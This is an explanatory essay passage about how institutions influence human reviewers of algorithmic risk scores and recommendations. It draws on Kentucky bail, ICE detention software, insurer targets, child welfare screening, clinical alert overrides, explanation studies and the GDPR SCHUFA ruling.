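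They also propose a neutral option, where the algorithm gives no recommendation when it is unsure. Suppose 100 defendants have the same middling score, and the judge can tell from the hearing which 50 have a 20% risk of missing court or committing a crime and which 50 have a 60% risk. If the algorithm recommends detention for all of them, her threshold for detention is 12.5% and she detains everyone, including 60 people who would have done neither. If the algorithm gives no recommendation, her threshold is 25% and she releases the 50 with the lower risk. Needless detentions fall from 60 to 20, but 10 of those released miss court or commit a crime. If each harmful release counts three times as much as a needless detention, the weighted total of the two errors falls from 60 to 50.

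McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the neutral option carries no penalty, there is always a rule for using it that does at least as well as either the algorithm or the reviewer alone. Finding that rule is harder, because the institution has to know how strongly its reviewers react to advice.

Reviewers may also treat a score on its own as advice. A doctor, for example, might read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test. The institution could then hide scores in the middle of the range. Hiding them removes information, so it helps only if the pressure from those scores did more harm than their information did good. The pressure also returns if reviewers suspect that a missing score means something alarming.

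If reviewers already see the score and share the institution's priorities, the model implies that an explicit recommendation adds only pressure. Kentucky happened to create a good test of whether such a recommendation has any effect.

### Kentucky adds recommendations to existing scores

Kentucky's courts were already using a risk score for defendants when the state legislature passed a law recommending how judges should respond to it. An officer of the court interviewed each defendant after arrest, added up points for facts such as previous failures to appear, and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), and the judge set bail within minutes. From 8 June 2011, the new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but it made no recommendation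 for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Because the formula for the score stayed the same, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013.

The legislature was asking judges for a big change. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but before the law only 32% went without money bail. A recommendation against money bail that matched judges' existing practice would have applied to scores below 4, but the law's recommendation applied to scores below 14. After the law took effect, the share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a baseline of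 31%.

Albright then compared defendants just on either side of the line. Someone with 13 points is hardly less risky than someone with 14, but only the person with 13 got the lenient recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to spare the person with 13 points money bail. Some of that gap came from other differences: judges were told "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and people with 14 points were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so her first estimate of the recommendation's effect is the increase of 6.2 percentage points.

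The law also required judges to discuss the risk level, which some might previously have skipped. To allow for this, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the labels had the same effect on every judge who heard them, judges would have heard them in about 80% of cases before the law. With that correction, the recommendation's own effect was between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

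Albright's main result is that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, from about 16 in every 100 cases to 21 or 22.

She also checked people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell without the label that they were low-risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Better information or less blame

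Albright tests two theories of why judges responded. If a recommendation only informs judges about a defendant's risk, it should have no effect on those who already know the risk level. If it also reduces the blame they face when a release goes badly, it should make them more lenient. Judges became more lenient, which is strong evidence against the first theory.

The blame theory is plausible. A judge whose released defendant commits a crime can point out that the legislature recommended the release. Albright mentions judges in New York City who told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also gives an opposite example from Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

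But the study did not measure blame, and other explanations also fit the results. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should defer somewhat to an elected legislature. They may have changed their minds about how lenient bail should normally be. Or they may have preferred the option that did not require a reason, even a two-word one, because they had only a few minutes for each call. An institution would want to know which explanation is right, because a judge who has changed her mind may stay lenient if the recommendation disappears, while one who wanted protection from blame probably won't.

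The size of the effect is also less certain than a range of 4.6 to 6.2 points suggests. The range allows for the possibility that some judges hadn't been hearing the risk level, but not for statistical error. The data cover less than three months before the law, which makes the earlier gap hard to measure precisely, and no record shows what the officer and the judge discussed on each call. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those cases out. She didn't study the defendants' later behaviour, so the results can't show whether the extra leniency was wise.

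Older evidence supports the main finding. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of mistakes in calculating the sentences that guidelines recommended. Judges' actual sentences tended to move in the same direction as the errors. The errors contained no information about the offender, so judges must have been responding to the recommendation itself.

### Immigration officers change the tool

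US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, decides whether to detain people while it tries to deport them. Since 2013, its officers nationwide have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment. It combines database records with an interview to rate a person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public, and recommends what to do. An officer agrees or disagrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

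At first the tool could recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of release on bond, or release under supervision. It could also make no recommendation, in which case staff decided. The override rates below are based on 228,095 decisions between July 2012 and December 2013, reported in an appendix to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015).

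| Recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 2,383 | 2.0% |
| Detain, but allow bond | 64,892 | 46,959 | 72.4% |
| Release under supervision | 1,558 | 519 | 33.3% |
| None | 41,971 | – | – |

The inspectors reported an overall override rate of 21.9%, but that figure includes cases with no recommendation to override. Without them, the rate is 26.8%. The rates for each type of recommendation are more informative. ICE's staff almost always accepted recommendations to detain someone without bond, but they rejected nearly three-quarters of the recommendations to allow bond. About 87% of all their overrides made the outcome harsher.

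ICE then changed the tool to suit its staff. It revised the scoring and the rules for combining scores in August 2013 and January 2014, and the override rate fell to 7.6% for January to August 2014. ICE presented this to the inspectors as a sign of progress, though it added that some overrides were desirable. The inspectors, however, pointed out that ICE was measuring whether the tool's recommendations matched the decisions that officers would have made anyway.

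*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes some of those revisions. ICE raised the scores for certain offences and moved the boundaries between risk levels, so that some people once rated a low danger were now rated a moderate one. It also stopped the tool from recommending release or bond for some combinations of risk and left those cases to supervisors. ICE had told supervisors from the beginning that they could override the tool to follow local detention policy. Evans and Koulish conclude that customary detention practice shaped the method of a tool that was supposed to reform that practice.

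A falling override rate can mean that reviewers have started to defer to the algorithm, or that the institution has rewritten the algorithm to match its reviewers' decisions. The difference matters a great deal to the people in custody. Once the algorithm was rewritten, a score meant to restrain officers instead made their existing habits look like a risk assessment.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

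ICE later removed two of the tool's possible recommendations, bond and release. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that the tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and release in June 2017, under President Trump. A court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) inferred roughly the same dates from ICE's case records. In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, however, an ICE spokesman said the tool could still advise on whether someone was eligible for bond, and that ICE's deportation officers always made the final decision.

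*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after the change took effect on 5 June 2017. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers did not reject advice to detain much more often than before, so they did not make up for the missing recommendation to release. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

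The result is striking because, according to Hausman, officers had overridden the release recommendation well over half the time before it was removed. But while it existed, an officer who wanted to release someone could cite it in support. After June 2017, officers who released someone were either going against the tool's advice or deciding without any.

Such cases also became rarer, because ICE cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds on the same day. The tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases. The inspectors' earlier figures suggest that the cut in referrals could have mattered as much as the loss of the release recommendation. In 2012 and 2013, the tool made no recommendation in 18% of cases, but those cases accounted for 63% of all releases. They may have been different kinds of cases from the rest, and ICE had changed the rules several times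 by 2017. Still, McLaughlin and Spiess's model would predict this pattern if officers were freer to use their own judgment when the tool gave no advice.

Hausman could not separate the effects of these changes from one another or from those of changes to the flight-risk scores that took effect at the same time. The Kentucky study is therefore better evidence about the effect of recommendations alone. The immigration study shows what an institution can achieve by changing several settings at once.

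Officers may also have been responding to a new president. Koulish and Evans found that officers in ICE's New York office began to depart from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software changed, and they describe the June version as formalising a policy already under way. That doesn't explain why releases fell suddenly on 5 June, but it does mean the software was only one part of a broader change. Koulish and Evans also argue in *Punishing With Impunity* (2021) that officers' punitive use of detention had defeated earlier attempts at reform from above. ICE's managers may have found it easy to change the software in 2017 because many of their staff already wanted to detain more people.

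The agency's structure probably also encouraged officers to follow the tool. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study often rejected recommendations to detain, while ICE officers almost never did. A supervisor reviews each ICE officer's decision and can reverse it, but a judge setting bail has no such supervisor. As Hausman suggests, officers may have followed the tool so closely because they lack independence.

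A tool that never recommends release also changes which mistakes anyone notices. An officer who needlessly detains someone is no longer overriding a recommendation to release. In terms of the model, ICE had removed the penalty for excessive caution and kept the one for excessive leniency. An audit of departures from the tool's recommendations will find only releases. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* (2024) summarises such an audit by the department's inspectors. From late 2021 to late 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the tool had recommended detaining, or about 3%. The inspectors sampled 266 of these releases and found that 71% lacked a sufficient justification.

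The same audit shows that an institution's influence depends on whether staff use the tool. In the year to September 2023, ICE skipped the assessment for a third of the people it detained. Its Newark office completed every required assessment, while its Denver office completed about a quarter. Officers in areas with low completion rates, such as Houston, said each office could do things its own way. The office that oversaw the process had closed in January 2017, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else.

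### Targets for following a prediction

Managers can also pressure reviewers by measuring their performance. A target for agreement with an algorithm works like a fixed burden on every override, because a reviewer who misses the target is in trouble even if all her overrides were correct.

The best-known dispute about such a target concerns naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth. It managed care for older patients in private Medicare plans who were leaving hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days of care a patient would need. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate, and that employees who missed this target risked discipline. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage.

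If the report is accurate, staff had almost no discretion left. 1% of an estimated 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across an employee's patients, she could give one person an extra week only by sending others home early. An estimate based on similar patients describes what usually happens, and many patients will reasonably need longer. Requiring stays to match the estimate would have turned it into a rule about how much care people should get.

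Patients' families made broader allegations in a lawsuit that month, claiming that UnitedHealth had used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care, and that patients who appealed won more than nine times out of ten. Even if correct, that figure is not the algorithm's error rate, because very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

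In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The contract claim relies on plan documents telling members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. He made no finding about whether the algorithm had in fact decided anyone's care.

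Pressure from managers can also improve decisions. Hausman cites work by Jonathan Mummolo on the New York City police department, which began requiring officers to document street stops more fully. Officers then made fewer stops and found contraband in a larger share of their searches. The paperwork seems to have discouraged stops that had little justification. However, it applied when officers used their power against someone, whereas a naviHealth employee under the reported target would have been in trouble for giving a patient more care than the algorithm predicted.

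### Management or an undisclosed change of policy

Institutions are entitled to influence their staff to pursue goals that a legislature has set, and using software to do it doesn't make that influence improper.

Kentucky's recommendations are a good example of legitimate influence. The legislature adopted them in a public law, and anyone could read which defendants they covered. Judges knew that the recommendation came from lawmakers, could see the risk level separately, and could depart from the advice by giving a brief reason. Voters who thought the policy too lenient knew the legislature was responsible. Fear of blame had already pushed judges towards detention before the law, which weakens the objection that the legislature exploited that fear when it should have persuaded them.

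ICE's change in 2017 has some of the same features. Defense One (2018) reports that the Department of Homeland Security told reporters it had removed the release recommendation to fit the president's executive order on border security. The order was public, and the president had won an election. An administration may lawfully decide to detain more people, within the limits set by Congress and the courts.

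The problem is how the agency made the change. An explanation appeared in the press only a year later, and the tool kept its name and still looked like an assessment of individual risk. Evans and Koulish report that it took more than six years of requests, appeals and litigation to obtain the tool's method and results. At one point the department said it had no records describing how the tool assessed risk. Immigration judges who review detention decisions don't see the tool's output, and neither do the detainees or their lawyers. Hausman reasonably concludes that an agency should be as open about a policy change it makes through an algorithm as about any other.

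Institutions need to be more open with officers as well as the public, because officers need to know what a score means. An institution can change the rule that turns a prediction into a recommendation without misleading anyone about the facts, as long as it says it has done so. But it misleads people if it changes the score to reflect its priorities and still calls the result a risk. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had dropped many of the original signs of flight risk, such as weak ties to the community, and replaced them with factors tied to its enforcement priorities. A supervisor who saw "high flight risk" would reasonably have taken it to mean that the person was likely to disappear.

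An agency that cannot lawfully order its officers to detain everyone in a category should not be able to get nearly the same result by configuring software and then pointing to the officers' right to disagree. Koulish and Evans argue that the law requires an individual decision, based on danger and flight risk, for people whom Congress has not made subject to mandatory detention, which rules out a blanket policy of detaining them. ICE can answer that an officer still decides every case, but how often officers disagree with the software, and what happens to them when they do, are better evidence of who made the decision than the officer's name on the form.

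## What the institution and the reviewer need to tell each other

An ICE supervisor can't judge when to depart from the flight-risk score without knowing that enforcement priorities have shaped it. ICE also can't learn why its staff disagreed with the score just by counting overrides. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that an institution needs to know how its reviewers will act before it can choose the right algorithm, and that reviewers need to know what the institution is trying to achieve.

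Even if the clerk's adviser knew for certain who would find work with a course and who would find it without one, she would still need to know the office's priorities, such as how much it wanted to encourage carers to improve their qualifications.

### Four layers of explanation

Tschiatschek and colleagues divide what needs explaining into four layers, each of which includes the one before.

| Layer | Question in the clerk's case |
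|---|---|
| Prediction | Why did the algorithm give him a 35% chance of finding work? |
| Recommendation | Why does a 35% chance lead to an offer of training? |
| Final decision | What do advisers do with such recommendations, and why? |
| Later effect on society | How will a year of these decisions change who is unemployed? |

The best-known explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, cover only the first two layers, the prediction and the recommendation. They don't cover the adviser, because she isn't part of the software, and they can't explain why the office set its cut-off at 40%. LIME makes small changes to a person's data, observes how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP takes the gap between a person's score and the average score and attributes part of it to each feature. If the average is 50%, it might attribute 10 points of the clerk's 15-point shortfall to his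 age and 5 to his last job.

The third layer is hard to explain because it depends on information that advisers have and the office never sees. The fourth layer requires a forecast. For example, if advisers keep turning carers away because few carers find work, even fewer may find work next year. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing managers how employment in each age group might change if advisers behaved differently, and showing advisers example cases in which the institution would want an override. They tested neither idea, but the second would take little effort, and a job seeker with a firm offer of work would be an obvious first example.

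### What reviewers need to know

An adviser at the invented office needs at least five kinds of information from it.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the algorithm predicts | Finding any job within three months is different from finding one that lasts |
| What it leaves out | She should ask about job offers if the database has no field for them |
| Its known errors | She can check work histories if the records are often incomplete |
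| The goals behind the cut-off | She can tell whether someone just above it has a good case for a place |
| What other advisers are deciding | Carers may be losing places across the city even if few lose them in her branch |

Staff on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline had little of this information. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports that Kawakami and colleagues found workers knew very little about how the screening tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of figuring it out. Kawakami's team spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The county had published technical documents about the tool but told its staff little because it feared they would alter the inputs to get the scores they wanted.

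Staff bet on what a family's score would be. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person changed the score. They correctly worked out that repeated reports about a family tended to raise its score. But many believed that larger families always scored higher, when the model gave the number of children a negative weight. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 although nothing in the case appeared to have changed.

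Workers also had trouble with the tool's prediction because they had to decide whether a child was safe now, while the score estimated the chance of removal from home within two years. One screener pointed out that an investigation could raise that chance, since only the agency can remove children. Some colleagues were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how much weight to give it.

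Workers did better when they knew which facts the tool had missed or misread. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had counted the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. This supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' earlier suggestion that workers caught the tool's faulty scores by checking them against other information. However, the interviews alone are not a reliable guide to the tool's influence. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendation, but then, while a researcher watched, switched from closing a case to investigating it after seeing the score.

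Nesta's *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a British innovation foundation's guide for public bodies, also draws on interviews with frontline staff. More than a third were ignoring their tool, and very few simply deferred to it, apparently because their training had strongly discouraged that. Nesta recommends helping staff understand a tool so that they are more likely to use its advice. But staff can use advice more often without getting better at recognising when it is wrong.

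### Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

Explaining to an adviser why the algorithm recommended training may not give them more control over the decision. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. Most later experiments have had similar results.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations.

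| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Overall accuracy | about 62% | about 65% |

Explanations improved accuracy because participants followed a mostly reliable system more often. Participants did not get better at rejecting its mistakes, and the small fall in that row could easily be chance. Even with explanations, they were about 10 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted every recommendation.

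The system based its advice on photographs and technical specifications, and some participants saw the separate assessment it made from each. Seeing these assessments raised the share of correct advice they followed from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. At these rates, showing the assessments would reduce accuracy if a system was right less than about 55% of the time.

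The harm came from cases in which the two assessments agreed. In those cases, people overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct, and both assessments came from the same underlying model, but people seem to have treated them as independent evidence. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference. An employment office could create the same problem by displaying separate scores for skills and work history if both relied on the same faulty record.

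Participants in this experiment were judging cars online, so they lacked the private information an adviser gets from an interview. But other studies also suggest that a convincing explanation can mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. When people without AI experience had chosen correctly and then saw a wrong suggestion with a text explanation, they switched to it 73.3% of the time. Bar charts were the most misleading format for people with AI experience, who switched 59.0% of the time.

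Large language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations increased people's reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving their average accuracy. More persuasive explanations slowed people's decisions and reduced the number who outperformed the AI.

Explaining an algorithm's recommendations can give the institution more control and the reviewer less. If reviewers accept more recommendations because the reasons sound good, whoever configured the algorithm decides more cases.

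Mishra and colleagues suggest their explanations failed because they described how the system reached its answer but gave people no new evidence about the car. By that reasoning, an explanation is more useful when the reviewer can check it. If the clerk's adviser reads that his score is low because he has not worked for three years, she can ask him and learn that he lost his job last month, whereas a paragraph about his "limited labour-market attachment" gives her nothing to check. Mishra and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people judged advice better after learning how likely it was to be correct, which is a good reason to tell reviewers about known errors.

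### Pointing to facts instead of giving advice

An institution could instead use the algorithm to choose which facts a busy reviewer should read. Guo and Spiess (2026) modelled this approach in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. The reviewer sees real entries from the file, which she can verify and combine with what she already knows. For the clerk, the software might highlight a forklift licence that expires next month, and for someone else, a gap in employment.

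A simulation tested the idea on records of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated reader tried to estimate each home's value and other characteristics from the facts the algorithm revealed. An error of 1 means the reader did no better than it would have without any facts.

| Facts shown | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home | 0.385 |
| One chosen for each home | 0.392 |
| Ten chosen for each home | 0.160 |
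| All 43 | 0.236 |

One well-chosen fact was almost as useful as a standard list of ten, and ten well-chosen facts were better than the whole file. But the algorithm had access to each home's recorded market value and, although it could not show that value, it selected the facts that would lead the reader closest to it. An employment office could not do the same, because it doesn't know in advance whether the clerk will find work. It would have to choose facts that supported its own prediction, and if that prediction was wrong, true facts could lead the adviser to the same mistake.

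The result also depends on how people interpret the selection of facts. Guo and Spiess distinguish naive readers, who take the highlighted facts at face value, from sophisticated ones, who also draw conclusions from what the algorithm left out. A method designed for sophisticated readers can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones, so they recommend designing for naive readers. Their main model assumes that the designer and the reader want the same thing, and their simulation involved no real people. An office that tried highlighting should at least let advisers open the full file.

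### What 40 removals could mean

The institution also needs to get information back. At the invented employment office, advisers removed 40 of the 300 people whom the algorithm had recommended for training. Suppose 90 of the 300 were carers. Suppose also that the algorithm gave the 40 people an average chance of about 30% of finding work within three months, so about 12 of them would be expected to find it. The office could then find any of the following patterns.

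| Explanation | Who the 40 were | In work after three months | Reason advisers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | A mixture from every branch | 34 | "Has a job offer" |
| Prejudice | 28 carers and 12 others | 13 | "Not motivated" |
| A data fault | 31 from one branch with a new form | 34 | "Work history is wrong" |

Outcomes help to distinguish the first pattern from the second, but not from the third. In the first and third, the advisers were right that most of the 40 didn't need a course, and the office can learn what to do next only from the advisers' reasons. If people had job offers, the office should add a question about offers to the form. If the new form was deleting people's work histories, the office should repair the records and recalculate everyone's score, even where the adviser never noticed the fault.

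Reasons are least useful for finding prejudice, since few advisers would admit to it and some would not be aware of it. The office would learn more from seeing that carers made up 30% of the people recommended but 70% of those removed. That still would not prove prejudice, because the courses might have clashed with school hours, but the office would know which files to read and which advisers to talk to. In practice, the 40 would probably include people from all three groups.

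The office also needs to know when the population has changed. Suppose the algorithm predicted that 410 of the 690 people who were neither recommended for training nor added by an adviser would find work, and only 300 did. A large employer may have closed, and the old link between people's features and their prospects may no longer hold. The office would not see this in its figures for three months, while an adviser might hear about the closure from a client the same day. She could not report it on an override form that only covers the individual.

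Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend reviewing the reasons when someone often departs from the algorithm's advice. But an office that looked only at those people would miss the errors that advisers leave uncorrected when they accept everything.

### What reviewers write when they override

Hospitals have long asked doctors to give reasons for dismissing prescribing software's warnings about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors often have to choose a reason from a menu before they can dismiss a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that common reasons included "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before". "Patient tolerated before" is information the doctor had and the hospital lacked, but "will monitor" is hard to check or learn from. A rarer reason, that the allergy record was wrong, could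 have helped a hospital correct its data.

Staff often override warnings without recording a useful reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overridden warnings in two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records who made the decision but not why. They typed their own explanation in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

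It would be unfair to blame only the staff. Even ten seconds of thought about each warning would have taken them more than 11,000 hours. Staff are also right to dismiss some warnings. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened a record. A high override rate for that warning would indicate a design fault, and a longer menu of override reasons would only have added to the work.

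Comments can be more useful when there are few enough for someone to read. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and left 98 comments. Some disagreed with the advice or said the patient could not tolerate the drug. Others thought another doctor should handle it, or complained that the warning interrupted their work. These problems need different solutions, and better predictions would solve few of them.

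At the invented office, explaining 50 overrides at two minutes each would take less than two hours for every 1,000 job seekers. That is little time, but requiring a form only for overrides discourages advisers from making them. The office could reduce that effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where advisers accepted the recommendation. It would also learn some of the reasons they agree.

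### Writing for the supervisor

Reviewers also have to believe that someone will use what they write. Allegheny County required workers to explain in writing why they overrode a high-risk default, hoping this would make them reflect and would reveal errors in the tool. The workers found it tedious, and some gave up. They often got no reply, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score had been right.

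They also knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months. Supervisors and screeners said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgment. A written reason was partly their defence against the accusation that they weren't using the tool.

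In such an office, advisers learn which reasons cause the least trouble. If managers accept "has a job offer" without question but telephone anyone who writes "this course is useless", the first reason will become more common whether or not it is true. The office could check for this by comparing the reasons with what happened later. If advisers reported job offers for 30 people and only 10 were in work three months later, either many of the offers fell through or the advisers were giving the reason their managers would accept.

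Advisers would be more likely to answer honestly if the office removed their names before sending their reasons to the people who maintain the algorithm. The office would still need to know who made a decision if someone complained, so it could keep the names in the case file. Advisers would also have more reason to write carefully if the office told them what it had changed as a result.

### When staff and the score have different aims

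Staff can also distort information because they understand the algorithm well. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on an eight-month study of a Midwestern child welfare agency, based on 55 meetings and interviews with 20 staff. Caseworkers had to assess foster children with a tool called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths. Its designers meant it to help people discuss a child's care, but the state also used the scores to calculate foster parents' pay.

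The more serious a child's needs, the more the foster parents were paid. If they helped the child recover, their pay could fall at the next assessment six months later. Caseworkers feared that unhappy foster parents would give the child up, so they raised scores to protect the placement. Caseworkers were supposed to consult teachers and others who knew the child, but because of heavy caseloads they usually spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial reason to exaggerate.

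Saxena and Guha, drawing on two years of fieldwork in Wisconsin, describe a more sympathetic case. One child became severely depressed every holiday season, and a foster parent had to stop work to look after the child. The tool considered only behaviour over the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores before the illness began. They were using private information to help the child, but they could enter it only as a false statement about the child's present condition. Those records would have misled anyone who later used them to judge whether foster care was working.

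A clearer explanation of the pay formula would not have helped, since staff already understood it well enough to get the figure they wanted. Allegheny's fear that informed staff might manipulate inputs was therefore reasonable. But the caseworkers in these studies manipulated scores because of what depended on them, and the state could have removed much of the temptation by setting pay differently.

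Caseworkers and a therapist also wanted different things explained, so a single explanation screen would have served neither well. The caseworkers wanted to know about the trauma behind a child's behaviour. The therapist wanted context when behaviour got worse, because children often seem to deteriorate at the start of successful therapy.

The agency also used a tool called 7ei, in which a team discussed and scored seven aspects of a child's and carer's situation, such as their relationships. The agency's leaders refused to combine the scores into a single index because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate one number. The leaders gave up a convenient measure of performance, but the teams kept a record they could use to plan a child's care.

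## When human review counts as meaningful

An employment office can give an adviser a good explanation of a jobseeker's score and still leave her no real chance to disagree with it. Whether she has that chance often matters in law. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and American courts have accepted risk scores in sentencing because a judge still makes the final decision. Institutions can therefore avoid a restriction by pointing to a human reviewer, and a regulator or court has to determine whether that person's review is meaningful.

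In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European national data protection authorities, advised that a "token gesture" of human involvement is not enough and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision (cited in Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025, *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*). For review to be meaningful, the reviewer also needs enough information and time to reach a different decision, and must be able to do so without being penalised.

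### Testing the five conditions

Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to make the change that the person concerned needs. Suppose the invented office can pay for exactly 300 training places, and lets advisers take people off the list but not add anyone. The 300 people recommended for training then get a real review. The other 700 don't, because an adviser who thinks one of them needs a course can't add that person. A reviewer who knows the case but can only refer it to a supervisor is in a similar position if the supervisor has never met the client and relies on the score.

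A competent reviewer understands both the tool and the subject of the decision. An excellent dermatologist may be unable to judge whether a stroke patient needs two more weeks of rehabilitation. But a reviewer doesn't have to outperform the algorithm to be competent. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, yet they were clearly in control of their decisions. Review can be meaningful without making decisions more accurate, so an institution that wants both has to check for each separately.

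Information is a harder condition to define. Suppose software flags a benefits claim as possible fraud, and the officer reviewing it has a whole afternoon but can't see why it was flagged. If she has the bank statements and can telephone the claimant, she can work out his entitlement herself, without the algorithm's reasons. Allegheny's hotline staff noticed wrong scores in much this way, although their screen showed only a number. But if the flag is the only sign that anything is wrong, she can't test it. Even if she finds nothing suspicious, the software may have detected something she can't see, and more time won't help. She needs either reasons she can check or her own access to the facts that settle the case.

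A reviewer may also have full authority to disagree but only seconds to review each file. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had found a mismatch between the patient's diagnosis and the treatment, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Even if the doctors dealt quickly with simple cases to save time for difficult ones, that average allowed only two minutes for every 100 files, enough to read perhaps one properly.

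The last condition, freedom from penalty, rules out targets such as the one naviHealth reportedly set for following its algorithm's predictions. Pressure can also run the other way. If an office watches for advisers who agree with the algorithm too often, an adviser who worries about looking passive may change a few harmless cases each month to improve her figures. The office could avoid this by reading a random sample of files and judging the reasons in them, whether or not she agreed with the algorithm.

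### When producing a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An institution may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

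Because Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, institutions might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this much harder on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only a general description and said the details were a trade secret. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA had made no decision about her, because the bank had refused the loan.

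The Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on the ruling, describes lenders as considering the score along with other factors. So a bank can't avoid the ruling just by showing that its staff also considered something else.

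The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have used the GDPR's right to an explanation against SCHUFA, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. A job seeker could face the same problem if an employment office bought its scores from a supplier.

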